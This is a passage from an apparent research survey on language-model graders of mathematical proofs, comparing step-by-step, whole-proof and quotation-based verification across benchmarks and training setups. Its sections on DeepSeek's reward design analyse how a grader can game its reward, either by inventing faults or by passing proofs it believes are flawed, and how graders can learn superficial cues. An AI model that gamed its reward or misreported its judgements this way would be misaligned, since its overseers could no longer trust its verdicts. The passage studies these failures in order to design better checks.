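Adding the vector d at the paragraph breaks made the model stricter, and adding a similar vector built from valid solutions made it more lenient. With a uniform push towards strictness, the model caught more errors but also rejected more valid solutions. If the model is already biased towards accepting before it starts a comment, asking for a comment on every step may produce more text without much more checking, at least in small models like this one.

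### The whole-proof verdict that is missing

These results don't show whether having to locate an error makes a grader accept fewer flawed proofs, because Pandit and colleagues compute the response-level score from the step labels and never ask a grader simply whether the proof is valid. GPT-5 passes 6% of the flawed solutions after labelling every step, but it might pass 3% or 20% if it only had to answer yes or no.

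The first-error prompt doesn't answer the question either, because its published score, like ProcessBench's, doesn't show the false acceptance rate. A proper test would give the same graders the same proofs in all three formats and count the acceptances in each.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) supplies one of the missing conditions, a single verdict on the whole proof, using the Hard2Verify solutions. However, it tests how to combine several such verdicts, which is a different question.

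### Longer readings and repeated readings

Pandit and colleagues found that longer reasoning improved grading. Moving from low to high reasoning effort raised the step-level score from 59.69 to 70.93 for gpt-oss-20B and from 61.46 to 74.64 for gpt-oss-120B. GPT-5's score rose by about 12% in relative terms.

Hard2Verify then tests whether several short gradings can match one long one. In this test, gpt-oss-20B graded every solution 32 times at low effort, and the verdict on each step was decided by majority vote over samples of 4 to 16 of these gradings. The votes did hardly better than a single short grading. The paper suggests that checking a proof is inherently sequential, so thinking longer about each step helps more than combining several quick gradings.

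The voting rule may be just as much to blame. At low effort, gpt-oss-20B's score implies that it caught fewer than half of the wrong steps, assuming it passed most of the correct ones. Suppose that a grader notices a certain error in 40% of its readings and wrongly objects to a certain correct step in 5%, independently each time. With three readings:

| Rule for failing a step | Wrong step caught | Correct step failed |
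|---|---|---|
| One reading | 40% | 5% |
| Majority of three | 35% | 0.7% |
| Any of three | 78% | 14% |

A majority vote across readings makes a lenient grader more lenient, because it discards errors that the grader finds in only a minority of them. Failing a step if the grader objects to it in any reading catches these errors but also produces more false alarms.

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments consistent with this. It had several models list the defects in each Hard2Verify solution and compared ways of combining the lists. Majority voting caught only 38% to 63% of the wrong steps, although 86% to 93% of the steps it flagged were wrong. Pooling all the reported defects captured most of the benefit of having several graders. Three readings by gpt-oss-120B, followed by a discussion among the three copies, reached a balanced F1 of 82.3, 13 points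 above the best single reading. So repeated readings can help a great deal if the rule for combining them keeps defects that only a minority of the readings find.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, ran the original every-step prompt eight times on GPT-5.4 mini and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. This caught around 90% of the wrong steps but added false alarms. Another of their procedures, which first rewrites the proof as self-contained modules, cut those false alarms by 28%. They also tried grading each original step in a separate call, with or without the rest of the solution included, and both versions did worse than the rewriting procedure.

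### Errors by stronger author models

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also served as graders, so the study can compare how well each catches its own mistakes and the others'. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest for all three to catch, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were the hardest, even for Gemini itself. This supports the view that stronger models make subtler mistakes, but the order doesn't follow strength exactly, since GPT-5 wrote a larger number of fully correct solutions than Gemini did.

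The rule about inherited errors may exaggerate the difference. Nearly all of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions were flawed, and they had the most steps, so a grader that caught one early mistake could be credited with a long run of wrong steps after it. Even so, the pattern suggests that a grader tested on weak models' proofs may do worse on proofs from strong models.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed 93% of its own correct steps but only 85% of GPT-5's. GPT-5's grading varied less from one author model to another.

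Pandit and colleagues found that, on most problems, a model labelled a larger share of its own steps accurately than it had written correctly. They take this to mean that verifying a solution is easier than producing it. But a grader that marks every step correct is also accurate on exactly the share of steps that are correct, so the comparison shows only that the model did better than such a grader on those problems.

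### Scores of 2026 models

On the original every-step prompt, there has been little visible progress since GPT-5's 85.8. Wang and colleagues, at Amazon, repeated that test with GPT-5.4 and got 85.3. They used their own prompt for everything else, and with it they obtained these step-level scores in August 2026:

| Grader | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 |
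| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 (open model) | 69.4 |

These numbers aren't evidence that Gemini has become worse since version 2.5 Pro scored 83, because they come from a different prompt. Under the Amazon prompt, a grader doesn't label every step. It lists defects, each with an explanation, a severity, evidence and the steps concerned, and any step it leaves out counts as passed. A grader that explains the original error well but doesn't list all the later steps that depend on it therefore loses credit for each one it omits. Opus 4.6's results are consistent with this, since 82% of the steps it flagged were wrong, but it flagged only 62.5% of the wrong steps. The change of prompt made little difference to GPT-5.4, and the study doesn't report the other models' results with the original prompt.

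The scores in the mid-80s may also be close to the highest achievable against these labels, because a grader with sound judgement could disagree with the annotators about which small gaps count as errors. With 200 solutions, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4 is about three points either way. A panel of five models, including GPT-5.4, discussed each solution and scored 84.4, hardly more than GPT-5.4 alone.

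*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer and harder test. Its grading part, VerifierBench, has 888 model-written proofs of university-level theorems, up to the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Kong and colleagues had an open model grade proofs several times and kept those on which its verdicts varied, so the collection leans towards proofs that are hard to judge.

They also rejected labelling only the first error. A model-written proof often contains a small slip before the error that invalidates it, and an annotator who stops at the slip never records the fatal error. Their experts read the whole proof and marked every recoverable error and the first fatal one. This removes some of the ambiguity that makes exact agreement on Hard2Verify's first errors hard to interpret.

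Each grader returns a verdict with its reasons, and Kong and colleagues score this output twice. The first score depends only on the verdict. For the second, another model, gpt-oss-120B, also compares the grader's reported errors and reasoning with the experts' analysis. Its assessments agreed with human experts' 96.7% of the time.

| Grader | Valid proofs passed | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1, verdict only | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reasons | Balanced F1, with reasons |
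|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 55.1% | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 55.8% | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 73.9 | 51.5% | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 39.1% | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 35.0% | 51.0 |

The best score is 65.1 when the reasons must also be correct and 76.0 for the verdict alone. In roughly a quarter of its correct rejections, GPT-5.5 gave reasons that didn't match the experts'. Claude Opus 4.8 seldom gave bad reasons for a rejection, but it passed 62% of the flawed proofs. Graders had to explain their verdicts in both cases, so the difference between the two scores measures how often a correct verdict came with the wrong reasons. It can't show whether asking for an explanation changed the verdict.

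GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs and accepted 112 flawed ones. In 94 of the wrongful rejections, it was too strict, for instance about a customary omission or a harmless choice of notation. Most of the flawed proofs it accepted had unjustified leaps, false claims or incomplete arguments.

A smaller open model trained on expert annotations outperformed both leaders on 94 held-out proofs. It scored 82.1 on the verdict alone, against 70.6 for GPT-5.5 and 69.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Part of the gain came from running the trained grader eight times and passing a proof only if all eight runs accepted it. This raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from 77% to 85%, while the share of valid proofs passed fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%.

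Kong and colleagues also tested Pandit and colleagues' suggestion that catching errors requires the ability to solve problems. They compared how well eleven models wrote proofs with how well they graded them, using 31 problems from the doctoral-level part. Better proof writers rejected more flawed proofs for the right reasons (rank correlation 0.78), but they also tended to accept fewer valid ones (correlation −0.49). GPT-5.5, the best proof writer, rejected almost half of the valid proofs in that subset.

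## Graders that must quote a fault and have it checked

Almost all of GPT-5.5's wrongful rejections on VerifierBench came from objections to harmless details, and about a quarter of its correct rejections were for the wrong reasons. If the grader first names a specific fault, a second reader could catch both kinds of mistake by checking it. Huang and Yang (2025) added this second check with prompts alone in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. Shao and colleagues trained a model to do it for DeepSeekMath-V2.

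### A bug report with quotations

In Huang and Yang's pipeline, a single general-purpose model writes a proof, tries to improve it, and then grades it under a separate prompt. The grading produces a list of issues, which they call a bug report. The model uses this report to correct the proof, and the cycle repeats.

The grading prompt gives the model the role of an olympiad examiner who only finds and reports issues. The model must not correct errors or fill gaps, presumably because it might silently complete an argument and give the proof's author credit for it. It checks the proof step by step and classifies each issue as a critical error or a justification gap. These are the same categories introduced earlier, because Mahdavi and colleagues took their quotation prompt from this pipeline.

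A critical error can be a wrong calculation such as 2 + 3 = 6, or a fallacy such as inferring A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D. (With A = 3, B = 2, C = 5 and D = 1, this would give −2 > 1.) The grader must skip whatever relies on the error and check any independent parts. If a proof treats even and odd numbers separately and the even case fails, the grader must still read the odd case.

An example of a justification gap is swapping a limit and an integral without showing that this is allowed. The grader describes the gap and then treats the step as proved.

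These rules suit a report that the author will use to repair the proof. If the grader stopped at the first error, the author would need a separate round of correction for each fault. A grader that followed Hard2Verify's labelling rule would also flag every step that inherits a mistake, which would tell the author nothing new.

The output opens with a one-sentence verdict and a list of findings. Each finding contains a direct quote of the faulty phrase or equation, a description of the problem, and the problem's class. A log of the whole proof follows, with a brief justification for each correct step and a longer explanation for each faulty one.

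The quotation ties a complaint to specific words, and a simple text search can confirm that those words are in the proof. The complaint can still be false. A grader of Proof 1, the valid proof in the opening example, could accurately quote "their average is at least the cube root of their product" and wrongly object that this inequality needs three different numbers.

### Reviewing the report

For this reason the pipeline has an optional step in which the model reviews the bug report and deletes any issue that isn't real. The remaining issues go to the author, who may also disagree with them. If so, the prompt encourages the author to rewrite the passage to make it harder to misunderstand. A false complaint therefore usually leads to a revision rather than the loss of the whole proof. Huang and Yang compare this to peer review, where a referee's mistake can still lead to a clearer paper.

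The pipeline accepts a proof only if the grader passes it in each of five separate runs. It abandons a proof if the grader keeps finding critical errors or major gaps.

Huang and Yang report no error rates for their grader, only impressions from long use. It seldom missed a critical error, and another run would very likely catch one it had missed. When it reported a critical error, the passage almost always needed some revision, even if the error wasn't critical. Some of the gaps it reported were steps a mathematician would accept without comment, which resembles GPT-5.5's behaviour on VerifierBench.

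The pipeline solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with each of three base models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The same models had scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% when MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, had each choose the best of its own 32 attempts. In the earliest experiments Gemini received hints for two problems, such as to try induction, but later runs solved both without hints. Huang and Yang offer the published proofs as the evidence for their result. MathArena then ran the pipeline independently on a 2025 contest for university students, where it raised Gemini's score from 57.7% to 94.5%.

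The pipeline also gave the models more time to reason, repeated attempts and many rounds of revision, so these gains don't measure the value of the bug report by itself. All three models failed on Problem 6, which asks about covering a grid with rectangular tiles. Gemini's proof assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares. A single tile that passes to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right of the one in another row disproves this, so the fault is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out.

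### Full reward for an invented fault

Shao and colleagues trained their grader on proofs of olympiad-style problems. Mathematicians scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1 on the scale described earlier. The grader had to write an analysis summarizing any issues and then give its own score. In the prompt, the researchers told it to discuss the key steps and any doubtful ones, but they didn't require quotations.

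With s for the experts' score and s′ for the grader's, the reward was

R = R_format · R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

R_format is 1 if the output contains an analysis and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. The formula does not depend on whether the analysis is true, so a grader could invent a fault and still earn full marks.

The remedy was *meta-verification*. A second model receives the problem, the proof and the grader's analysis, and judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. To train it, experts rated the first grader's analyses. An analysis gets 0 if all its reported faults are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them hold up, it gets 1, reduced to 0.5 if its wording is inaccurate or its score doesn't fit the faults it lists. This rating, R_meta, then became a third factor in the grader's reward:

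R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta

The proofs from the opening example show the effect. Proof 2 deserves a 0 because step 3 claims that S = T, and Proof 1 deserves a 1. The table assumes that the output has the right form and that the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Grader's analysis | Score given | Reward from score alone | R_meta | Reward with meta-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof 2: step 3 is false | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
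| Proof 2: steps 1 and 3 are false | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Proof 2: step 1 is false | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Proof 2: no fault | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Proof 1: no fault | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Proof 1: step 2 has a small gap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the grader's own scores stayed the same. The grader was trained to satisfy the meta-verifier, so its analyses may have improved less than this rise suggests. The average could also have risen partly because the grader reported fewer faults, since an analysis that reports none can earn full marks. A large shift of this kind is unlikely because the accuracy of the grader's scores didn't change. But Shao and colleagues don't report false acceptances and false rejections separately, and an increase in one could have offset a decrease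 in the other.

### What a clean report leaves to check

In the fourth row of the table, the analysis misses an obvious error but still has an R_meta of 1. This is because the meta-verifier's instructions require it to treat a report of no faults as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. The instructions also exclude the grader's favourable comments about the proof from what the meta-verifier checks.

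The reason for this rule is practical. A reported fault may take only a minute to check, but confirming that a proof has no fault requires grading the entire proof again, which is the difficult task the second reader was supposed to avoid. Huang and Yang's review has the same limit because it goes through the issues in the bug report, so an empty report leaves it nothing to check.

Reviewing a finished report can therefore change a verdict only from reject to pass, because the reviewer can delete faults but never adds them. Deleting an invented fault may correct a wrongful rejection, but deleting a real one by mistake turns a correct rejection into a false acceptance. The review can thus lower the false rejection rate but not the false acceptance rate.

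During training the effect is less simple, because the grader can adapt to the reward. Suppose a grader believes that a proof has a 60% chance of containing a fatal error and a 40% chance of being perfect, but it can't find an error. If the reward depends only on the score, a 0 earns 0.6 on average and a 1 earns 0.4, so the grader does best by rejecting the proof and making up a reason. With meta-verification, the made-up reason earns nothing. A 0 with no fault listed earns only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, because the reward is halved when the score doesn't fit the analysis. A 1 still earns 0.4, so the grader now does best by passing a proof that it believes is probably wrong.

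The same reward also encourages the grader to look harder, since it can now earn full marks on a flawed proof only by finding the real error. Which pressure is stronger depends on how much better the grader can get at finding errors, and the published results don't settle this.

Checking faults can still reduce false acceptance indirectly, by making it practical to require many readings that find no fault. The following table shows how often a proof passes every reading if the readings are independent.

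| Proof | 1 reading | 5 readings | 16 readings | 64 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, and the grader notices in 10% of readings | 90% | 59% | 19% | 0.1% |
| Flawed, and the grader never notices | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Valid, with a false alarm in 5% of readings | 95% | 77% | 44% | 4% |
| Valid, with a false alarm in 1% of readings | 99% | 95% | 85% | 53% |

A grader that reads a proof 64 times and rejects it if any reading reports a fault will catch almost every error it notices even occasionally. With a 5% false alarm rate per reading, it would also reject nearly every valid proof, while at 1% it would accept about half of them. With fewer false alarms, the grader can therefore use a stricter acceptance rule, which catches more flawed proofs.

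In its most compute-intensive search, DeepSeekMath-V2 revised its candidate proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 gradings. Human experts judged that it solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam.

To label new training proofs, Shao and colleagues also had the grader analyse each proof several times and the meta-verifier vote on each analysis that reported a fault. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score were confirmed, the proof got that score. If no analysis produced a confirmed fault, the proof got a 1. Unclear cases went to experts or were discarded. This procedure entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and quality checks found that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

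More readings don't help with the second row of the table. If a grader can't detect a certain kind of error, a proof containing it passes every time. The labelling procedure would then mark that proof as correct and train the next grader on the label.

### A direct measurement of fault checking

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) provides the clearest measurement of what fault checking contributes. Its system, OSVerify, separates proposing faults from checking them. A model searches the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, always with the full text in view, and lists every fault it suspects, including doubtful ones. A checker then classifies each fault 16 times as unreal, minor or substantial. A fault's score is its share of "substantial" votes, and the proof's score is its highest fault score. The system rejects the proof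 if that score exceeds a threshold.

The threshold allows a fair comparison with other graders, because one can set every grader to reject the same small share of valid proofs and then count how many flawed ones each rejects. Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with a method that collects 16 verdicts on the whole proof from the same model, gpt-oss-120b, and scores the proof by the share of verdicts that reject it. The table shows the percentage of flawed proofs each method rejected when it could reject at most 5% of the valid ones.

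| Test set | Repeated whole-proof verdicts | Proposed and checked faults | Same, with a trained checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (undergraduate competition) | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |

On the Putnam set, false acceptance fell from about 62% to about 30% with the same limit on false rejection. OSVerify makes many more model calls than taking 16 verdicts requires, but on the research problems it also did better when both methods had the same number of tokens. Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test proofs, so every method would probably do somewhat worse in practice. The comparison also changes two things at once, since OSVerify both searches the proof in pieces and checks what it finds.

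Nie and colleagues tested the checking step alone by comparing how well the same model judges a whole proof and a single proposed fault. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen bad item a worse score than a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.68 for whole proofs and 0.90 for individual faults. The items differ, so the gap isn't a pure measure of difficulty, but it supports the assumption behind both 2025 systems that a named fault is easier to judge than a whole proof.

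The method also fails when none of the proposed faults is real, because the checker then has nothing to confirm and the flawed proof passes. On Hard2Verify this had become the main obstacle, and training the checker brought no further gain. On the Putnam set, the main obstacle was the checker. When no false rejections were allowed, OSVerify with the untrained checker rejected none of the flawed proofs, because at least one valid proof had a harmless fault that scored as high as any real one. Training the checker raised the share of flawed proofs rejected to 85.8%. The sixteen votes hadn't helped the untrained checker because it made the same mistake in every one.

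### Giving the second reader more to check

A report that finds no faults can't be checked, and some 2026 systems try to get around this. One way is to give the second reader an answer key. On VerifierBench, Kong and colleagues' meta-verifier has the experts' list of errors, so it can identify both the real faults an analysis missed and the faults it invented. They also used it to train two versions of a grader, in a rare direct test of whether to reward the right verdict alone or only the right verdict with the right reasons.

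| Grader (94 held-out proofs) | Valid proofs passed | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Trained on the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Trained on the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |

Rewarding the reasons reduced false acceptance by about five points and hardly changed false rejection. If checking faults only prevented wrongful rejections, false rejection should have fallen instead. A likely explanation is that the answer key let the meta-verifier reward finding the real error as well as not inventing others. But with 94 proofs, five points is at most four or five proofs, so the difference could be noise.

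The step-by-step grader by Barkallah and colleagues has no answer key. It looks for errors in a rewritten version of the proof. A second reader, run with a separate prompt, then marks each suspected error as genuine or a false alarm, since some come from the rewriting, and looks for real errors that the first search missed. The second reader can therefore turn a pass into a rejection, but it has to read the whole proof.

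*QED* (2026), an open-source system for attempting open problems, requires its grader to report on every assertion in a proof, not only the faulty ones. The grader must state the claim, quote the proof's justification for it, list what it depends on, and mark it as pass, fail or uncertain. A second reader can therefore test the report even when it finds no faults. For example, a pass looks doubtful if the quoted justification is only "clearly". Huang and Yang's log and the DeepSeek analyses also contain some reasons for accepting steps, but DeepSeek's meta-verifier is instructed to ignore them.

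### Doing without the check

Other teams check faults only partly or not at all. *ProofVerifier* (2026) trains a grader with a reward for the right yes-or-no verdict and adds a second model that judges the fluency of the output. A grader could satisfy both parts of this reward by giving the right verdict and supporting it with a well-written but invented fault.

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe NVIDIA's entry to IMO 2026, which used only part of DeepSeek's design. They fine-tuned one of their models on about 415,000 examples, about 52,000 of which were meta-verifications. For reinforcement learning, they largely followed DeepSeek's rewards but removed the component that Shao and colleagues had used to reward the author model for assessing its own proof honestly. During the contest, two models each graded every candidate proof eight times, and the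 system accepted a proof only if all 16 gradings gave it full marks. The system added critiques of rejected proofs to the prompts for the next round of revision, with no separate step to confirm that the faults were real.

The system scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal threshold, with full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Its own graders had estimated about 32 points, and a separate jury of models that graded the proofs afterwards gave about the same total. The whole discrepancy came from Problems 3 and 6. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that model graders share a blind spot. Neither 16 readings nor an independent jury removed the small excess, as one would expect if the graders never notice certain errors.

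None of these experiments isolates the effect of requiring a quotation. Mahdavi and colleagues compared Huang and Yang's prompt with others, but the prompts also differ in strictness and in what counts as a pass. No published test appears to have removed only the quotation requirement. DeepSeek's grader doesn't have to quote anything, yet its meta-verifier can still check the faults it reports. A second reader may need only a claim specific enough to be shown wrong, and the quotation may mainly save time finding the passage.

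## NVIDIA's comparison of whole-proof and step-by-step judging

The NVIDIA study comes closest to a direct comparison of the formats. Mahdavi and colleagues gave one model the same proofs under three prompts, and in a separate experiment they compared judging the whole proof with judging each step. In both experiments, the stricter option accepted far fewer flawed proofs but rejected many more valid ones. Other researchers have reported clear gains from checking proofs piece by piece, which need to be reconciled with these results.

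### Three prompts on one model

The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open reasoning model, and each verdict was the majority of five. The general prompt is an adaptation of the one used for ProcessBench. Another comes from the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of model-written proofs graded by people. The third is Huang and Yang's quoting prompt. Their instructions differ in several ways at once:

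| Prompt | Go through the steps in order? | Report a location? | When does a proof pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Yes, stopping at the first error | No | No step contains an error |
| Open Proof Corpus | Not required | No | It would earn at least 5 of 7 points |
| Quoting | Yes, with a written log | Yes, a quotation for every issue | Every step is rigorously justified |

Mahdavi and colleagues tested the prompts on 204 proofs from recent competitions, few of which were valid. They also used solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of these solutions had the right answer and half had a wrong one. Because the two groups are the same size, the published precision also gives the share of wrong-answer solutions accepted, which is shown in the last column. The bottom two rows show the same model after further training.

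| Prompt | Proofs: precision | Proofs: recall | Right-answer solutions accepted | Wrong-answer solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18.28% | 99.89% | 74.9% | 54% |
| Open Proof Corpus | 22.88% | 99.96% | 67.4% | 44% |
| Quoting | 57.58% | 87.06% | 15.5% | 8% |
| Open Proof Corpus, after training | 54.03% | 94.57% | 17.2% | 10% |
| Quoting, after training | 49.66% | 95.81% | 22.7% | 12% |

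On the competition proofs, the precision and recall figures imply that the quoting prompt led to about 80% fewer false acceptances than the Open Proof Corpus prompt, but false rejections rose from almost none to 13%.

On the numerical problems, it mostly made the grader reject more solutions, whether their answers were right or wrong. Acceptance fell by about three quarters for solutions with the right answer and by about four fifths for those with a wrong one. A solution that passed was therefore hardly more likely to have the right answer than before (65% against 60%, a difference within the variation between runs). The grader rejected 84.5% of the solutions with the right answer, though some of these probably had bad reasoning and deserved to fail. But if the grader had become better at finding mathematical errors, it should have separated solutions with right answers from those with wrong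 ones more clearly.

The quoting prompt led to even harsher grading with a stronger model, gpt-oss-120B. Compared with the Open Proof Corpus prompt, it raised precision on the competition proofs from 46% to 94% but lowered recall from 99% to 45%. It accepted 2% of the numerical solutions with correct answers.

### Location or strictness?

The quotations may not explain the drop in false acceptances. The quoting prompt also gives the grader a fault-finding role and a higher standard of rigor, which could make it stricter even without quotations.

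The general prompt's rule is nominally stricter than requiring five points out of seven, yet more flawed proofs passed under it than under the Open Proof Corpus prompt. Qwen's outputs averaged about 8,500 tokens under both the general and the quoting prompt. So neither an instruction to go step by step nor a longer output explains the difference. Some mixture of the quotations, the fault-finding role and the standard of rigor must explain it, but the experiment can't separate them. Isolating the effect of the quotations would require adding a quotation requirement to the Open Proof Corpus prompt and changing nothing else.

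### Training closed most of the gap

Mahdavi and colleagues then trained Qwen with reinforcement learning on about 3,000 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus. The reward depended only on whether the verdict matched the human label, so when a grader used the quoting prompt, quoting the right passage did not increase its reward.

After training, the two prompts gave similar results. The grader with the Open Proof Corpus prompt became much stricter, accepting about three quarters fewer flawed proofs. The grader with the quoting prompt became more lenient, accepting about 50% more flawed proofs than before but rejecting only 4% of the valid ones. Training can therefore make a grader almost as strict as the quoting prompt did, without requiring it to point to a specific error.

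That fits poorly with the view that localization makes a grader look more closely. It suggests that much of the quoting prompt's effect came from moving the threshold for passing a proof. Precision on the numerical problems barely changed with training either. The study's explanation is that the model learned to calibrate its verdicts and to recognize faults of style, such as missing justifications, rather than to follow the mathematics better.

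The training data may have encouraged this. On test proofs from the same corpus, a trivial rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. The rule failed every proof whose problem mentioned a triangle, and passed any other proof only if it contained a dividing line of three hyphens. Models often fail at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the valid proofs, tend to separate sections with such lines. A grader trained on these labels could pick up similar cues, though nobody has shown that this one did.

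### A false bijection that GPT-5 accepted

A whole-proof verdict can also be wrong when the grader is much stronger than the model that wrote the proof. GPT-5 passed seven of the 48 flawed olympiad proofs mentioned earlier, which were written by the weaker gpt-oss-120B. (The paper gives GPT-5's accuracy as 87.2%, but 41 of 48 is 85.4%.) Including a reference solution in the prompt didn't help, and neither did a majority vote over five verdicts.

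One of the seven proofs concerns the question of which positive integers k make

(1/(n+1)) · Σ C(n, i)ᵏ, summed over i from 0 to n,

an integer for every positive n. The answer is every even k, and the proof gets this right. To show that even k work, it notes that the sum counts tables of zeros and ones with n rows and k columns, where every column has the same number of ones. It then writes the rows around a polygon with n + 1 corners, leaving one corner marked. Rotation sorts these arrangements into groups of n + 1, so their number is divisible by n + 1.

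The proof is correct up to this point. It then claims that arrangements and tables correspond one to one, which is false. The marked corner can be in any of n + 1 places, so each table gives n + 1 arrangements. For n = k = 2 there are 6 tables and 18 arrangements. The argument also never uses the assumption that k is even. If it worked, it would prove the claim for odd k too, but the first half of the proof shows that the claim is false for odd k.

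GPT-5's one-paragraph summary described the bijection and the counting as clear and noted that the conclusion matched the known answer. A grader that had to judge the one-to-one claim separately might have counted a small case, or it might have found the claim clear again. The NVIDIA study didn't test GPT-5 this way, but it did use gpt-oss-120B to judge single steps.

### One step at a time

In this experiment, the model first split each proof into steps by inserting separators. It then received the proof once for every step, with that step highlighted, and judged whether the step was correct. A proof passed only if all its steps did. The experiment used a different test set of 429 competition proofs that experts had scored out of seven, with six or seven counting as valid. The baseline judged each proof as a whole with the Open Proof Corpus prompt, again taking the majority of five verdicts.

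| gpt-oss-120B | Precision | Recall | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof | 73.62% | 78.51% | 89.12% |
| Every step | 89.43% | 36.36% | 85.11% |

These figures imply that about 94 of the 429 proofs were valid, which is enough to calculate the error rates. The quoting prompt was also run on this set with the same model, so its results can go in the same table.

| gpt-oss-120B | False acceptance | False rejection |
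|---|---|---|
| Whole proof | about 8% | 21% |
| Every step | about 1% | 64% |
| Whole proof, quoting prompt | about 0.4% | 74% |

Step-by-step judging accepted about 4 flawed proofs instead of 26, but it also accepted only 34 valid ones instead of 74. The drop in accuracy looks mild because most of the proofs are flawed, so a grader that rejected everything would have been right 78% of the time.

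Mahdavi and colleagues concluded that a whole-proof verdict works best. But step judging was clearly better than the ordinary whole-proof prompt for picking out a few proofs that are very likely right. It is hard to say whether it was better than an equally strict whole-proof prompt. The quoting prompt got a similar result with a single judgment per reading, so the all-steps rule may be just another way to raise the threshold.

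### The price of requiring every step to pass

The nine-step example from the opening section generalizes. With independent false alarms at a rate of a per sound step, a grader rejects a valid proof of n steps with probability

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

| Steps | a = 2% | a = 5% | a = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% | 65% |
| 20 | 33% | 64% | 88% |

A grader that judges most steps correctly can still have a false rejection rate like NVIDIA's 64%. A 5% error rate per step is enough if the proofs have twenty steps, and 10% is enough if they have ten.

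For a proof with exactly one bad step, let b be the probability that the grader misses it. The proof passes only if the grader misses that step and also raises no false alarm on the others, which happens with probability

b(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹.

With b = 20%, a = 5% and n = 10, this is about 13%. False alarms lower it from 20%, so some of these correct rejections are for the wrong reason.

The chance that a valid proof passes divided by the chance that a flawed one does is (1 − a)/b, which doesn't depend on the number of steps. In this simple model, a longer proof is less likely to pass whether or not it is valid, but precision stays the same. False alarms alone therefore can't explain why precision rose from 74% to 89% in the experiment. The judging model must have been better at catching bad steps, at least relative to how often it passed good proofs.

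The assumption that false alarms are independent fails in both directions. False alarms often cluster, for instance when a grader objects to notation that appears throughout a proof. If half the valid proofs trigger no false alarms and the other half trigger them on 10% of steps, the average is still 5%, but the grader rejects 33% of valid ten-step proofs instead of the 40% expected under independence.

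A bad step in a proof can make later steps look wrong too, which gives the grader more chances to reject the proof. But if the bad step rests on a misconception that the grader shares, the grader may accept both the step and everything built on it.

Correlation between step labels may also explain why Hard2Verify showed no such collapse. Its graders labelled all the steps in a single response, so their overall opinion of the proof could influence every label. NVIDIA's method judged each step separately, and highlighting a step may have suggested that something was wrong with it.

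### Why Guo and colleagues found a gain

Mahdavi and colleagues had tried step judging partly because of good results in an earlier study, *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The study collected 204 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, Chinese contests and a public dataset called OpenMathReasoning. Two open reasoning models wrote the solutions, and graduate students judged the reasoning. On the 146 problems with a definite answer, 80.1% of the answers were right, but the students found the reasoning sound in only 39.7% of solutions.

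Their grader, ParaStepVerifier, also judges each step in a separate call and applies the all-steps rule. Each call includes the earlier and later steps, but the grader must judge whether the current step follows from what came before. The prompt lists common errors to check for, such as circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities and guessing from examples.

Guo and colleagues tested the step-by-step format and the error list separately, with four models as graders. They report F1 with "flawed" as the positive class, the reverse of NVIDIA's convention. The full method raised F1 for all four models, including from 52.9 to 74.3 for QwQ-32B and from 75.9 to 83.4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

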